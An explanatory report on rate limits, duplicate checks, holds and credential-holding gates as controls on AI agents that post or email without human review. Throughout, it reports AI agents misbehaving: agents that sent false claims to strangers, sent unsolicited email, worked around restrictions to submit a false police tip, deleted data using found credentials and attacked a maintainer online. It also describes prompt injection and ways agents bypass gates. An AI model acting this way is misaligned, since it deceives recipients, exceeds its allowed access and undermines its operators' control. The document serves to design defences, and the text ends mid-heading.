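# Rate limits, duplicate checks and delayed publication as controls on automated posting

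## Agents that post without review, and the four controls

In automated posting, a program publishes posts and comments or sends emails without a person reading each message first. Weather alerts and scheduled announcements have gone out this way for years, but a person wrote the text or at least the template. An AI agent built on a language model writes the text, picks the recipient and sends the message. Its operator can apply four controls before a message reaches the public: a cap on the number of messages, a check for repetition, a check on characters and format, and a waiting period during which someone can withdraw the message. None of these controls tests whether a message is true or whether anyone wants to receive it.

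### The AI Village emails

The AI Village is a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage. A group of AI agents, each with its own computer, internet access and Google account, pursues goals set by the staff. In autumn 2025 two of the goals were to reduce global poverty and to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents built a benefits eligibility checker and a word game, then began promoting them by email. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a post by Shoshannah Tekofsky on the project's site, reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached a person.

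The falsehoods grew as the emails went on. One charity, Heifer International, turned down two of the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that the charity's reply amounted to "social proof", and tens of emails later Claude Opus 4.1 was describing the tool as validated by Heifer and in use around the world, although its own memory notes still recorded the rejection. In the emails about the word game, most of the agents were accurate at first and started making false claims after five to ten messages, so someone who read only the first few would have found little wrong.

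On 22 December the staff gave the agents a new goal, to do random acts of kindness, and asked them to get confirmation that each act was appreciated. The agents mostly chose to send thank-you emails to strangers. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and 31 on the second, though a Claude model wrote this timeline entry and it may contain errors. Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, received a thank-you email from Claude Opus 4.5 on Christmas Day and responded with a furious public post.

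Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the project's logs. At 18:37 UTC, the agent reported that it had found Pike's address in the public record of a code change. Six minutes later, it reported that it had sent the email. This was its third such email in half an hour, after ones to Anders Hejlsberg and to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, who replied only "Stop."

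Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the agents had not emailed many people until recently and that the team had not yet worked out how to handle this. The team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited email, by adding an instruction to their prompt, the text that describes their situation and task. Binksmith conceded that this should probably have happened when the agents first wrote to charities, but also put the time wasted at close to nothing. The timeline dates the formal rule to 26 December. Thirty-seven minutes after announcing it, Binksmith added a second rule against comments and proposed code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, because the agents had already begun preparing those instead.

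Willison expected agents to make mistakes. He faulted the project for letting them write to strangers without human review, and thought its talk of factual errors missed the point. The Village has since moved towards that view. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, a set of answers from June 2026, says agents must use a tool to request approval before they contact anyone who has not written to them first.

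The Village is an experiment with an audience, but the same kind of email is now common elsewhere. In *Laying it on thick*, Robin Sloan (2026) noted a sharp increase in promotional emails evidently tailored to each recipient by a program. In *How Agents Changed The Way I Manage Email*, John Voorhees (2026) described a "tidal wave" of AI-generated pitches.

### Agent, gate and credentials

In this report, an agent is a program that chooses and takes actions, such as posting, without a person directing each step. In the Village, an agent runs as a loop. The language model receives a prompt with its instructions, its memory and recent events, and outputs text that names one action, such as typing or clicking. A server carries out the action, takes a screenshot and sends the model a new prompt. Because the model only produces text and other software acts on it, a control can be placed in that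 software, where it does not depend on the model.

Credentials are the passwords, keys or tokens a service uses to recognise an account's owner, and anyone who holds them can post from that account. Each Village agent could use its own Gmail account, so it could send emails immediately and without review.

A gate is the code that every message must pass before publication. It holds the account's credentials, and the agent cannot change it. GitHub uses something close to this for agents that work on its users' projects, as described in its *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026). The agent has read-only permission. To post a comment, it submits a structured request, which the system records in a file. A separate job with write permission then picks up the file, validates the request, applies the limits, strips dangerous content and posts the comment. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026)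 gives the principles behind this design, including "don't trust agents with secrets" and "stage and vet all writes". The job rejects any request that is invalid, exceeds the limit or causes an error. Here, a gate "fails closed" if it publishes nothing when a check cannot run.

The definition excludes much that operators might call a gate. The Village's instruction not to send unsolicited email doesn't qualify, because the agents kept their accounts. The newer approval tool doesn't qualify either, because an agent that skips it can still open Gmail. Willison noticed that even closing the accounts would not have been enough, since an agent with free use of a browser could register a new email address elsewhere.

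### The four controls

Tekofsky wrote in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the year's incidents could all have been foreseen, but that it is hard to predict how severe a given failure will be or what form it will take. That is a reason to want controls that don't depend on correctly guessing what the agent will do wrong.

A rate limit caps how many messages may pass in a given time. The form used here is the token bucket, which allows a burst of *b* messages and then *r* more per hour. It counts messages regardless of their content.

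A duplicate check compares each new message with those already sent or waiting. It looks for near-duplicates, which are messages whose wording largely overlaps with an earlier one, and for repeated idempotency keys. An idempotency key is a label attached to one intended action, so a repeated key identifies a retry and the gate does not carry out the action twice.

Character validation mechanically checks a message's encoding, characters, length and format. It can stop garbled text or a post with an empty template field where the date should be. It would not have stopped most of the Village's invented addresses if they were correctly formed, because a made-up address can have the same format as a real one.

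A hold is the fixed time *D* that an accepted message waits before the gate automatically publishes it. During this time, called the cancel window, a person or a monitoring program can withdraw the message. How well the hold works depends on the detection time *T*, measured from when the first faulty message enters the hold until someone or something stops the agent.

A hold is different from a pause between actions, though the two are easy to confuse. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes fixed delays of ten seconds between assignments of work to an agent and five seconds between launches of automated jobs. These delays spread out a burst of actions. They are too short for anyone to review the next action, and nobody is expected to.

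The email to Pike could have got past all four controls. It was one of three in half an hour, which many reasonable rate limits would allow. Its text was about Pike's own career, so a comparison with the other two might well have found little overlap, and its format was fine. Only the hold could have stopped it, and only if somebody had checked the queue in time and seen a problem. By contrast, Haiku's 24 and 31 emails a day are the kind of volume that a rate limit restricts. GitHub's specification acknowledges that, in its own design too, an agent can still produce plausible but inappropriate content within the limits. It recommends monitoring and periodic review to address the remaining risk.

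### Reviewing every message, or deleting afterwards

Under per-item review, a person approves each message before it is published. With the Village's approval tool, for example, the agent submits the recipient and the text, and staff allow the message only if it should be of substantial value to the recipient. No mechanical check can apply that standard, and applying it would very probably have stopped the message to Pike.

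Per-item review differs from a hold mainly in that a message stays unpublished if nobody responds, whereas under a hold it goes out. Review is therefore safer when the reviewer is asleep, but it doesn't work for an account that has to keep posting during those hours. GitHub's specification says manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation, though GitHub still offers it for sensitive operations. The reviewer's workload also grows with the number of agents and the hours they run. The Village started with four agents running two hours a day, and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports 27 running eight hours a day, which is 27 times as many agent-hours in which a request can arise.

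The alternative is rule-setting, in which a person fixes the limits and exceptions in advance and steps in only when needed. All four controls work this way, so the person uses judgement to choose the numbers instead of to review each message.

Deleting a message after publication is the easiest remedy but the weakest. A sender cannot count on recalling an email once it has arrived. A public post can be taken down, but by then followers may have read it, copied it or acted on it. Someone also has to know that the message exists. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The tip had done little harm because it was marked as spam in the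 site's records and never forwarded to the police.

### The order of the checks

A message passes through the gate in this order:

1. Format check. The gate rejects anything malformed.
2. Duplicate check. The gate compares the message with what it has already published and with what is waiting in the hold.
3. Rate limit. The gate accepts the message if any allowance is left, and deducts one from the allowance.
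4. Hold. The message waits for the time *D*, and anyone with the authority can cancel it.
5. Second check. The gate looks at the message again just before release.
6. Publication. The gate uses the credentials to post.

The format and duplicate checks come before the rate limit so that rejected messages don't count toward the hourly quota. If the rate limit came first, an agent that kept resubmitting one garbled post could use up the quota, and a correct post would then have to wait.

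The rate limit comes before the hold so that the queue stays manageable for whoever watches it. If the gate counted messages only on release, a runaway agent could fill the queue with hundreds of them, and that person would have to search through them all to find the one that matters.

The second check tests for changes made while a message waits. A member of staff may have posted the same news by hand, tightened a rule or switched the agent off. The gate can test for all of these if someone has recorded them where it can read them. If the second check cannot run, the gate fails closed and the message stays where it is.

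### A museum's account

One invented example runs through the calculations that follow. A museum lets an agent run its public account. The agent writes and publishes posts about opening hours, exhibitions and events, normally 12 a day, and nobody reads them beforehand. The museum's gate has these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Burst, *b* | 5 messages |
| Steady rate, *r* | 2 messages an hour |
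| Hold, *D* | 30 minutes |

The gate rejects a message that arrives when no allowance is left and does not store it for later. In normal operation the agent should rarely reach the limit, since 12 posts a day is an average of one every two hours.

Then a fault makes the agent attempt 100 posts an hour, 200 times its usual average. The kind of fault matters as much as the number of posts. If the agent never receives confirmation that a post has gone through and keeps resubmitting the same notice that the museum closes early today, the duplicate check should catch nearly all of the repeats. If it has instead misread the calendar and writes a new, well-formed post each time about an exhibition that does not open until next year, the format check finds nothing, the duplicate check may find little, and the outcome depends on the rate limit, the hold and the detection time. *T* might be a few minutes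 if a program raises an alarm at the first run of refusals. If detection depends on a member of staff happening to look at the account, and the fault begins on a Friday evening, *T* could be the whole weekend.

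## Why the limits must sit outside the agent

Limits in the gate's code apply regardless of what the model outputs. The museum could instead skip the gate and write the limits into the agent's prompt: post at most twice an hour, never repeat a notice, and wait 30 minutes before publishing. That takes five minutes and would probably work on most days, but only while the rules remain in the model's context and the model applies them as the museum meant.

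### Limits written in the prompt

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer, on her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed, but it began deleting her inbox. In posts quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue explained that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process at once, the agent's software replaces older text with a summary. This process lost Yue's instruction. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's settings, but didn't know whether she had missed one.

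Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, according to her post quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026). Her small test could not have revealed the problem, because the instruction disappeared only once there was enough text to compact. A posting agent that runs all day could likewise follow a limit in the first hour but lose it by the tenth.

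An instruction can also remain in force but fail to cover what the agent does. Before Claude Haiku 4.5 sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic had instructed it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything with destructive consequences. The Greek news site Reporter.gr's *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία* reports that the instructions did not expressly rule out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields blank, which is at least consistent with the ban on personal data. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, more than two months later, and shut down the automated test that had produced it. It has since built tools that automatically detect and block this kind of behaviour.

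In a separate case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour it found "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A posting limit is this kind of restriction because it can keep an agent from finishing its task.

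Instructions are still worth writing because they can cover things that no counter can measure, such as whether the recipient would welcome a message. An agent that follows them will also seldom reach the gate's limits. But an operator who wants to know the most posts the agent could publish in a night should consider only the limits in code.

### GitHub's Safe Outputs

Privilege separation means splitting a system so that the program exposed to untrusted input lacks the power to do damage, while a second, simpler program has that power and checks each use of it. GitHub's Safe Outputs design for agents follows this principle. The agents run inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. By default, every program in a job can see the same passwords and keys. GitHub considers this dangerous because agents read text written by strangers, such as bug reports.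 An attacker can hide instructions in that text (prompt injection) and get the agent to search files and logs for credentials and publish them in a comment.

That is why the agent can only file requests, which a second job checks and posts. The agent also runs in an isolated container, where a firewall restricts its internet access. It doesn't hold the key for the language model service, which is kept in a separate program. The small server that records the requests cannot post to GitHub either. Once the agent has finished, the second job receives the file of requests through GitHub's storage.

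The 1 October 2026 version of the GitHub specification forbids passing requests through a shared folder or a network connection. Stored files leave a record and make tampering evident.

The agent receives a success message as soon as the server records its request, but GitHub's user documentation, *Safe Outputs*, warns that this message confirms only the recording. The agent's summary can therefore list a comment as posted even though the second job later rejects it, and an operator who reads only that summary would think the comment had been posted.

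The second job works through seven stages in a fixed order. Six are checks and the seventh is the posting itself.

| Stage | What the job does | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Structure | Compares the request with the template for its type | Rejects the request |
| 2. Limit | Counts requests of each type against the maximum | Rejects the whole batch |
| 3. Text cleaning | Removes dangerous content | Rejects what it cannot clean |
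| 4. Links | Compares web addresses with a list of allowed sites | Removes the link |
| 5. Target | Confirms that the agent may write to this project | Rejects the request |
| 6. References | Replaces temporary labels with real item numbers | Rejects the request |
| 7. Posting | Sends the request to GitHub | Returns an error |

Stages 4 to 6 apply only to requests that contain a link, another project or a temporary label. A request that fails a check never reaches stage 7.

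The rule at stage 2 is stricter than the museum's. If an operator allows three comments and the agent requests four, GitHub posts none of them, whereas the museum's gate would accept posts until the allowance ran out. GitHub can do this because the job checks all the requests together after the agent has finished. An excess is then a sign that something went wrong with the whole run. The drawback is that one surplus comment blocks three good ones. The limit also applies to each batch separately, so it does not restrict how often the agent runs. GitHub lists repeatedly creating the permitted maximum as one of the threats.

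The design also restricts where the agent can write. Unless the operator decides otherwise, a comment goes to the item that triggered the run, and the second job identifies that item without input from the agent. A similar rule for email would let an agent reply only to people who had written to it, so it could not write to Rob Pike.

A limit is only effective if the agent cannot change it. In GitHub's workflows, the limits are lines in a configuration file, and changing a maximum from 1 to -1 removes it. GitHub computes a short fingerprint of the configuration when it prepares the workflow and checks that it still matches before running. Anyone who can alter the project's source can still rewrite the whole workflow, so GitHub recommends code review and protected branches. These protections matter more if the agent is allowed to merge code changes, which GitHub offers as an experimental option.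 The operator then has to make sure that those changes cannot alter the file containing the limits.

The trusted side is also vulnerable when it reads things the agent has written. The agent can write to its working folder, and a trusted program later looks there for the project's code. An attacker who controls the agent could plant a folder labelled with another project's address to make the program use the wrong code. GitHub has added several defences, but concedes that a false label can still redirect a permitted operation to a different folder. A museum's gate has the same problem on a smaller scale if it lets the agent state which account a post is for, or whether a post is urgent.

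GitHub concedes that these controls still leave a risk of plausible but inappropriate content within the limits. A polite comment that recommends the wrong fix for a bug would pass all six checks, and so would the museum's posts about next year's exhibition. GitHub offers a preview mode that shows what the second job would have posted, which is a sensible way to start, but in normal operation many kinds of output are posted without review.

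### What happened when Moltbook changed its rules

Moltbook is a Reddit-like social network for AI agents that opened on 27 January 2026. A person typically installs it as an add-on to OpenClaw. Two files describe the site's features and rules, and a third is a checklist that the agent downloads from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes and works through. Moltbook can therefore give new instructions to a very large number of agents by editing one file.

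Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, used this to study how agents respond to rules. They collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They identified six changes from 41 archived copies of the files and compared activity in the seven days before and after each one. For the last change, the period after was four days.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Result |
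|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Agents check in every 30 minutes instead of every 4 hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | In an agent's first 24 hours, at most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | First-day actions per agent: 32.91 to 3.96 (−88%) |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day: 24,055 to 4,167 (−83%) |
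| 25 February | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post appears; looser rules on following others | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 (+160%); flagged as spam: 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 (−48%) |

The researchers conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. They say agents ignore general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it becomes an explicit step in the checklist. This conclusion would favor putting limits in code, but the study's figures provide little support for doing so.

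Two of the supposed hard constraints were changes of wording. The cryptocurrency rule was a sentence in the file that describes the site's features, telling agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion. The redesign included the sentence "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", and the researchers attribute the 48% fall in posting directly to it. If they are right, the largest fall in posting in their data came from an instruction that agents could ignore. Other explicit steps in the redesign did little. Agents were told to give priority to replies on their own posts, yet the share of threads in which the original author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%.

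Moltbook may also have enforced the cryptocurrency rule in code. A later version of its file describes automatic removal of cryptocurrency posts in any community that has not opted to allow them. But the share of such posts in the main community rose back to 53% after 25 February, which is hard to reconcile with a working filter there at the time. The archived instructions show what Moltbook told the agents, but not which posts its server rejected.

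The newcomer caps are a better candidate for a hard constraint, but newcomers averaged 3.57 posts on their first day, down from 3.78, which would be impossible if each were limited to three. Perhaps nothing enforced the cap, or the researchers' "first day" did not match Moltbook's 24 hours. The later Moltbook file sets a different limit for newcomers, one post every two hours, which would allow an average of 3.57.

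Nearly all of the 88% fall came from actions other than posting, which dropped from about 29 per newcomer to 0.4. A cap of 20 comments could cause that drop only if a small minority of newcomers had been writing almost all of the comments. Commenting also fell across the whole site that week, from a peak of 2.2 million comments in a day between 4 and 6 February to below 10,000 by 11 or 12 February. That fall is far too large for a rule about newcomers to explain.

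The 83% drop in cryptocurrency posts probably also overstates the rule's effect. The rule did not apply to other posts in the same community, so they offer a rough comparison. Cryptocurrency's share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts fell from about 35,000 a day to about 7,500, or 79%. At that rate, cryptocurrency posts would have dropped to about 5,100 a day without the rule. They dropped to 4,167, so the rule might account for a reduction of a little under a fifth. The week before the rule included the site's busiest days for posting.

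Zerhoudi and colleagues may have judged the puzzle too harshly. It is a garbled arithmetic problem, for example about a lobster that slows down, and according to Moltbook a post stays hidden until the agent solves it. After the change, 66.8% of posts were still waiting for a correct answer, up from 28.7%. Attempts rose by 160%, but the number that passed rose only from about 7,300 a day to 8,700. The researchers counted every post that agents created, so the rise in spam doesn't show that readers saw more of it. Posts from the week before 25 February were already marked verified or pending, so Moltbook may have introduced some form of the check before the file mentioned it.

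All agents received each change at about the same time, so there was no control group. The periods also overlap. The week after the 5 February change includes the newcomer caps, and the week after the puzzle arrived includes the redesign. The puzzle was introduced along with looser rules on following, which could have raised posting by themselves. The researchers suggest that an influx of new agents hid the effect of the comment limit. That is possible, but the result doesn't show whether the limit worked.

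It is unclear how many of the accounts were agents that read the files. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days of Moltbook, notes that the data don't show whether an account is autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes people who bypassed agent verification to run high-volume spam. A script that publishes the same cryptocurrency message all day never reads the checklist, so its behavior is not evidence of whether language models follow instructions.

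The study does show why an average is the wrong thing to rely on. Even if the cryptocurrency rule really had prevented 83% of the posts, there would still have been more than 4,000 a day. A museum with one agent needs to know the most that agent can publish during a bad night. A cap in code sets that maximum, provided every post goes through it, whereas an instruction in a prompt does not, however well agents follow it on average.

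### Ways round a gate

The museum's gate has no effect on posts that bypass it, and an agent can find a way around it without being especially clever or trying to escape.

In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the agent had found a second credential, an access token, in an unrelated file. Jer Crane, the company's founder, had created the token to add and remove web domains. He says in heise online's *AI agent deletes data* that nothing warned him during the token's creation that it could also delete databases.

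The same could happen with a posting account. The museum may have given a token to a scheduling tool years ago, or left one in a script that a contractor wrote. When it sets up the gate, it should revoke every existing token, issue a new one and store it only in the gate. It should also check what a token permits, since Crane thought the token in that case was harmless. The platform's own limits may not help, because some platforms, including Moltbook, count requests separately for each key, so an agent with two keys would have two allowances.

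An agent may be able to post through a browser that is already logged in. When someone logs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, which sends it back with each request. Whoever controls the browser can then act as that user without the password. Suppose the museum's agent looks up event times in an office browser that a staff member once used to log in to the museum's public account. The agent can open the site, type a post and click the button. Revoking the tokens may not end that session. The agent needs its own browser profile with no saved logins, and staff need to know not to use that profile.

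In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the proposal. The agent apparently responded with a blog post attacking Shambaugh, and left a link to it under the closed proposal (Willison 2026; Mossdorf, *WTF*). Closing the proposal kept the code out of matplotlib, but the agent could still publish on a blog, where Shambaugh had no say. Similarly, the AI Village's agents turned to GitHub after staff told them not to send unsolicited email.

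The Philadelphia tip form didn't require an account, so taking away every password and token would have made no difference. The same is true of any contact form or open comment box on the web. An operator can only block these submissions by restricting which sites the agent can reach, as GitHub's firewall does. That is harder when the agent needs the web for research, because a firewall that lets it read a page will often let it submit a form there too. The museum's agent is easier to restrict. It needs only the events calendar, the opening hours and the gate, so the museum can block everything else.

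## Rate limits

The museum's gate allows a burst of five posts and then two more an hour. These two numbers set the maximum the agent can publish in any period, regardless of what it writes or how often it tries.

### The token bucket

The gate keeps a count of tokens, and each token pays for one message.

1. The count starts at *b*, which is 5 at the museum.
2. It rises by *r* per hour, so the museum gains a token every 30 minutes. It stops rising when it reaches *b*.
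3. If a message arrives when the count is at least 1, the gate accepts the message and subtracts 1.
4. If the count is below 1, the gate refuses the message and subtracts nothing.

The gate can accept at most *b* + *rt* messages in any period of *t* hours. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens when the period begins and gains at most *rt* during it. Each accepted message uses one token, and the count never falls below zero. This limit doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so it applies equally to a confused model and a script stuck in a loop. The 30-minute hold doesn't raise the number of posts that can appear in a given period, because it delays them all equally.

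When the fault makes the museum's agent attempt 100 posts an hour, or one every 36 seconds, the first five pass in under two and a half minutes. The sixth passes half an hour after the first, and another passes every 30 minutes after that. After three hours the gate has accepted 5 + 2 × 3 = 11 posts instead of 300.

Over a full day the bound is 5 + 2 × 24 = 53 posts, more than four times the usual 12. If the fault starts at six on Friday evening and someone finds it at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later, the bound is 131 posts.

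The burst accounts for nearly all the posts allowed in the first few minutes but very few of those allowed over a weekend. Cutting *b* from 5 to 2 would lower the weekend bound by three posts, whereas cutting *r* from 2 to 1 would lower it by 63. But a low hourly rate is awkward on a day when the museum has a lot to announce. The museum can instead keep its existing bucket and add a slower one that allows a burst of 10 and then 0.75 posts an hour, or 18 a day. Each post must take a token from both buckets. The three-hour bound is still 11, but the daily bound falls from 53 to 28 and the weekend bound from 131 to 57.

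Staff need their own allowance because a token bucket hands out tokens regardless of how important a post is. While the agent is posting out of control, it takes each new token within 36 seconds. A staff member who tries to post a correction through the same bucket at a random moment has at most a 2% chance of finding a token.

In a stricter version, every refusal also resets the count to zero. An agent that keeps trying every 36 seconds gets only its first five posts, even over a whole weekend, because the count never gets back to 1 between attempts. The drawback is that an agent can lock itself out by resubmitting one refused post too quickly.

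### Why a daily cap can let through double

A simpler limit counts the posts in each calendar day and resets to zero at midnight. Suppose the museum set a cap of 24 a day and the fault began at 23:45. The agent would attempt 25 posts before midnight, and the gate would accept 24. The gate would accept another 24 by 00:15, for a total of 48 posts in half an hour, compared with six under the token bucket.

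Any cap that resets at a fixed time has this weakness, and lowering it only makes the double allowance smaller. The gate could instead count the posts in the previous 24 hours, whenever those began. This removes the problem at midnight, but the agent can still use the whole day's allowance in a few minutes. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, deals with bursts by dividing its daily posting limit into smaller limits for half-hour intervals, according to the help page on which X lists its limits.

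### What a limit can count

A limit on messages would treat an email to 50 people the same as a note to one colleague, even though the email takes up 50 people's time. Counting recipients accounts for the difference. Counting only new recipients restricts how many strangers the agent can approach while leaving it free to continue conversations.

An operator or platform can also restrict whom an agent writes to, rather than how often it posts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that since 23 February, X has let most programs reply through its API (the interface that software uses to post) only if the author of the original post mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts. Enterprise customers are exempt. Such a rule can stop a single unwanted reply, which no reasonable rate limit would do, but it doesn't limit how many replies a program sends to people who mention it.

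Separate limits for different actions add up. Each day, an unverified account on X can make 50 original posts and 200 replies, follow 400 accounts and send 500 direct messages, a total of 1,150 actions. An agent that reaches one limit can switch to another kind of action. A single bucket for all actions would limit the total, but the museum's agent might then use all its tokens on likes and have none left to announce that the building is closed. It would help if some actions used more tokens than others. If a like uses a tenth of a token and an email to a stranger uses two, the total number of tokens used in any period still cannot exceed *b* + *rt*, by the same reasoning as before.

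X counts an account's actions together whether they come from the website, a phone or another program, so using a second device doesn't raise the limit.

GitHub can limit how often each person starts an agent. This partly fills a gap left by its limits on each batch of requests, which do not restrict the number of batches. In GitHub's example, each user may start five runs an hour. If the operator also allows three comments per run, one user can cause at most about 15 comments in that hour. By default, the limit exempts anyone with permission to change the project. That is reasonable if the danger is a stranger who keeps triggering the agent, but it does not protect against a trusted colleague's faulty script.

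### Many accounts under one operator

If one operator runs *k* accounts and each has its own token bucket, the bound becomes *k*(*b* + *rt*). Ten accounts with the museum's settings could publish 530 posts in a day. The museum can avoid this by making its accounts share one bucket, since its gate holds all their credentials. A platform often can't do the same because it doesn't know which accounts belong to the same operator.

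Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, shows how large *k* can get. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts operating the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. One person could control hundreds of agents, and Moltbook had no way to detect or prevent their coordination. It also did not limit how much a single operator could post.

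Li collected 405,707 comments from Moltbook's first days and found that four accounts had written 131,399 of them (32.4%). On the 877 posts where more than one of the four commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts. That is likely, although unrelated scripts monitoring the same list of new posts could also comment within seconds of each other.

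These four accounts wrote 118,199 of their comments with a readable time on a single day, 5 February, an average of nearly 30,000 each. Moltbook's instructions had limited agents to 100 comments a day since 31 January, so its server evidently wasn't enforcing the limit on these accounts. With enforcement, they could have written only 400 comments in total that day, and the operator would have needed 1,182 accounts to write the same number. That would have been an obstacle, but perhaps not a large one, because a simple script could register new agents. An operator with 88 agents, the average, could have written 8,800 comments a day within the limit.

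X faces the same problem on a larger scale. Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm posting anti-AI data center* describes a network of 200,000 accounts that X reported in August 2026. Under X's limits for unverified accounts, a network that size could publish 10 million posts and 40 million replies a day without any account exceeding its limit. X linked only 200 of the accounts to the campaign against data centers, but even those could have made 10,000 posts a day.

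### The virus throttle

More than 20 years ago, researchers at Hewlett-Packard Labs designed a rate limit for much faster programs, computer worms. A worm spreads without anyone's help by scanning the network for vulnerable machines and copying itself onto them, and each new copy does the same. In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Matthew Williamson pointed out that an infected computer tries to reach as many different machines as possible, as fast as possible, while a healthy one makes fewer connections and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. He proposed limiting only the connections to new machines.

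Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, built a working version. It runs on the computer that might become infected and handles each outgoing connection as follows:

1. The throttle keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines. Connections to these pass immediately, however many there are.
2. If the request is for a new machine and the list has room, the throttle adds the machine to the list and lets the connection through.
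3. If the list is full, the request waits in a queue.
4. Once a second, the throttle releases the request at the head of the queue, along with any others for the same machine. That machine replaces the oldest one on the list.
5. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

For new contacts, this works much like a token bucket with a burst of at most five and a rate of one per second. The main difference is that it delays the excess instead of dropping it. Twycross and Williamson chose delay because a limit will sometimes catch legitimate traffic, and a user may not notice a one-second wait.

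They tested the throttle on two real worms, Nimda and SQLSlammer, and on a test worm they could set to any speed. The test worm was safe to run because it could spread only to machines on which they had already installed part of it. An article by Williamson, Twycross and two colleagues in Virus Bulletin (2003) adds results for slower settings. The last column of the table is a simple estimate. If a worm attempts *s* connections a second and the throttle releases one, the queue grows by *s* − 1 a second and should reach 100 after 100/(*s* − 1) seconds.

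| Worm | Attempts per second | Time until blocked | Connections let through | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test worm | 2 | 106.1 s | 104 | 100 s |
| Test worm | 5 | 26.5 s | 25 | 25 s |
| Test worm | 10 | 11.2 s | 11 | 11.1 s |
| Test worm | 20 | 5.44 s | 5 | 5.3 s |
| Test worm | 100 | 0.91 s | 1 | 1.0 s |
| Test worm | 200 | 0.02 s | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Nimda | 120 | 0.25 s | 1 | 0.8 s |
| SQLSlammer | 850 | 0.02 s | 0 | 0.1 s |

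The estimate is close for the slower worms, but the throttle blocked the fastest ones sooner than estimated. One likely reason is that the throttle counts every repeated attempt to open the same connection, which fills the queue faster. Nimda's speed is also uncertain. Twycross and Williamson give 120 attempts a second in their table and about 200 in their text, while the *Virus Bulletin* article gives 300 to 400. At 400, the estimate would be 0.25 seconds, which matches the measured time.

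The researchers then released Nimda on an isolated network of 16 machines, with ten runs for each setting. Without throttles, it infected all 16 in about 20 minutes. With throttles on every machine, it didn't spread at all. Throttling only some of the machines was much less effective, and throttling half of them barely slowed the infection. Twycross and Williamson report that with 12 machines throttled, Nimda reached about half the network in 20 minutes and still hadn't reached every machine after 70. Virus Bulletin reports that it infected all of them in about an hour. The four unthrottled machines could keep scanning for others to infect for as long as they ran. A posting limit has the same weakness if one old password or token still bypasses the gate.

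The throttle barely affected ordinary use. In a two-month trial with three users, about 98% of more than 80,000 connections passed without delay. The longest wait was five seconds, which happened once, and the users didn't notice the delays. The sample was small, however. The researchers also acknowledge that web crawlers and notification services would be hard to throttle because they contact many machines quickly.

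Williamson also built a version for email and tested it with real viruses. Email needs different settings because people write to a larger set of recipients but seldom add new ones. The *Virus Bulletin* article suggests keeping a list of about 20 recent contacts and allowing one new address every ten minutes.

Those settings would stop a virus that mails everyone in an address book, but they might not stop an agent that sends email more slowly. One new address every ten minutes allows 48 in an eight-hour day. Claude Haiku 4.5's 24 and 31 thank-you emails a day would have stayed within that limit if it had spaced them evenly, and Claude Opus 4.5's three in half an hour, including the one to Rob Pike, matched the permitted rate exactly. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues write in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* that the method works only if normal traffic differs significantly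 from the traffic it is meant to stop. Nimda was hundreds of times faster than normal use, but an agent that writes to a few strangers an hour is hardly faster than a busy press officer.

### A growing queue is an alarm

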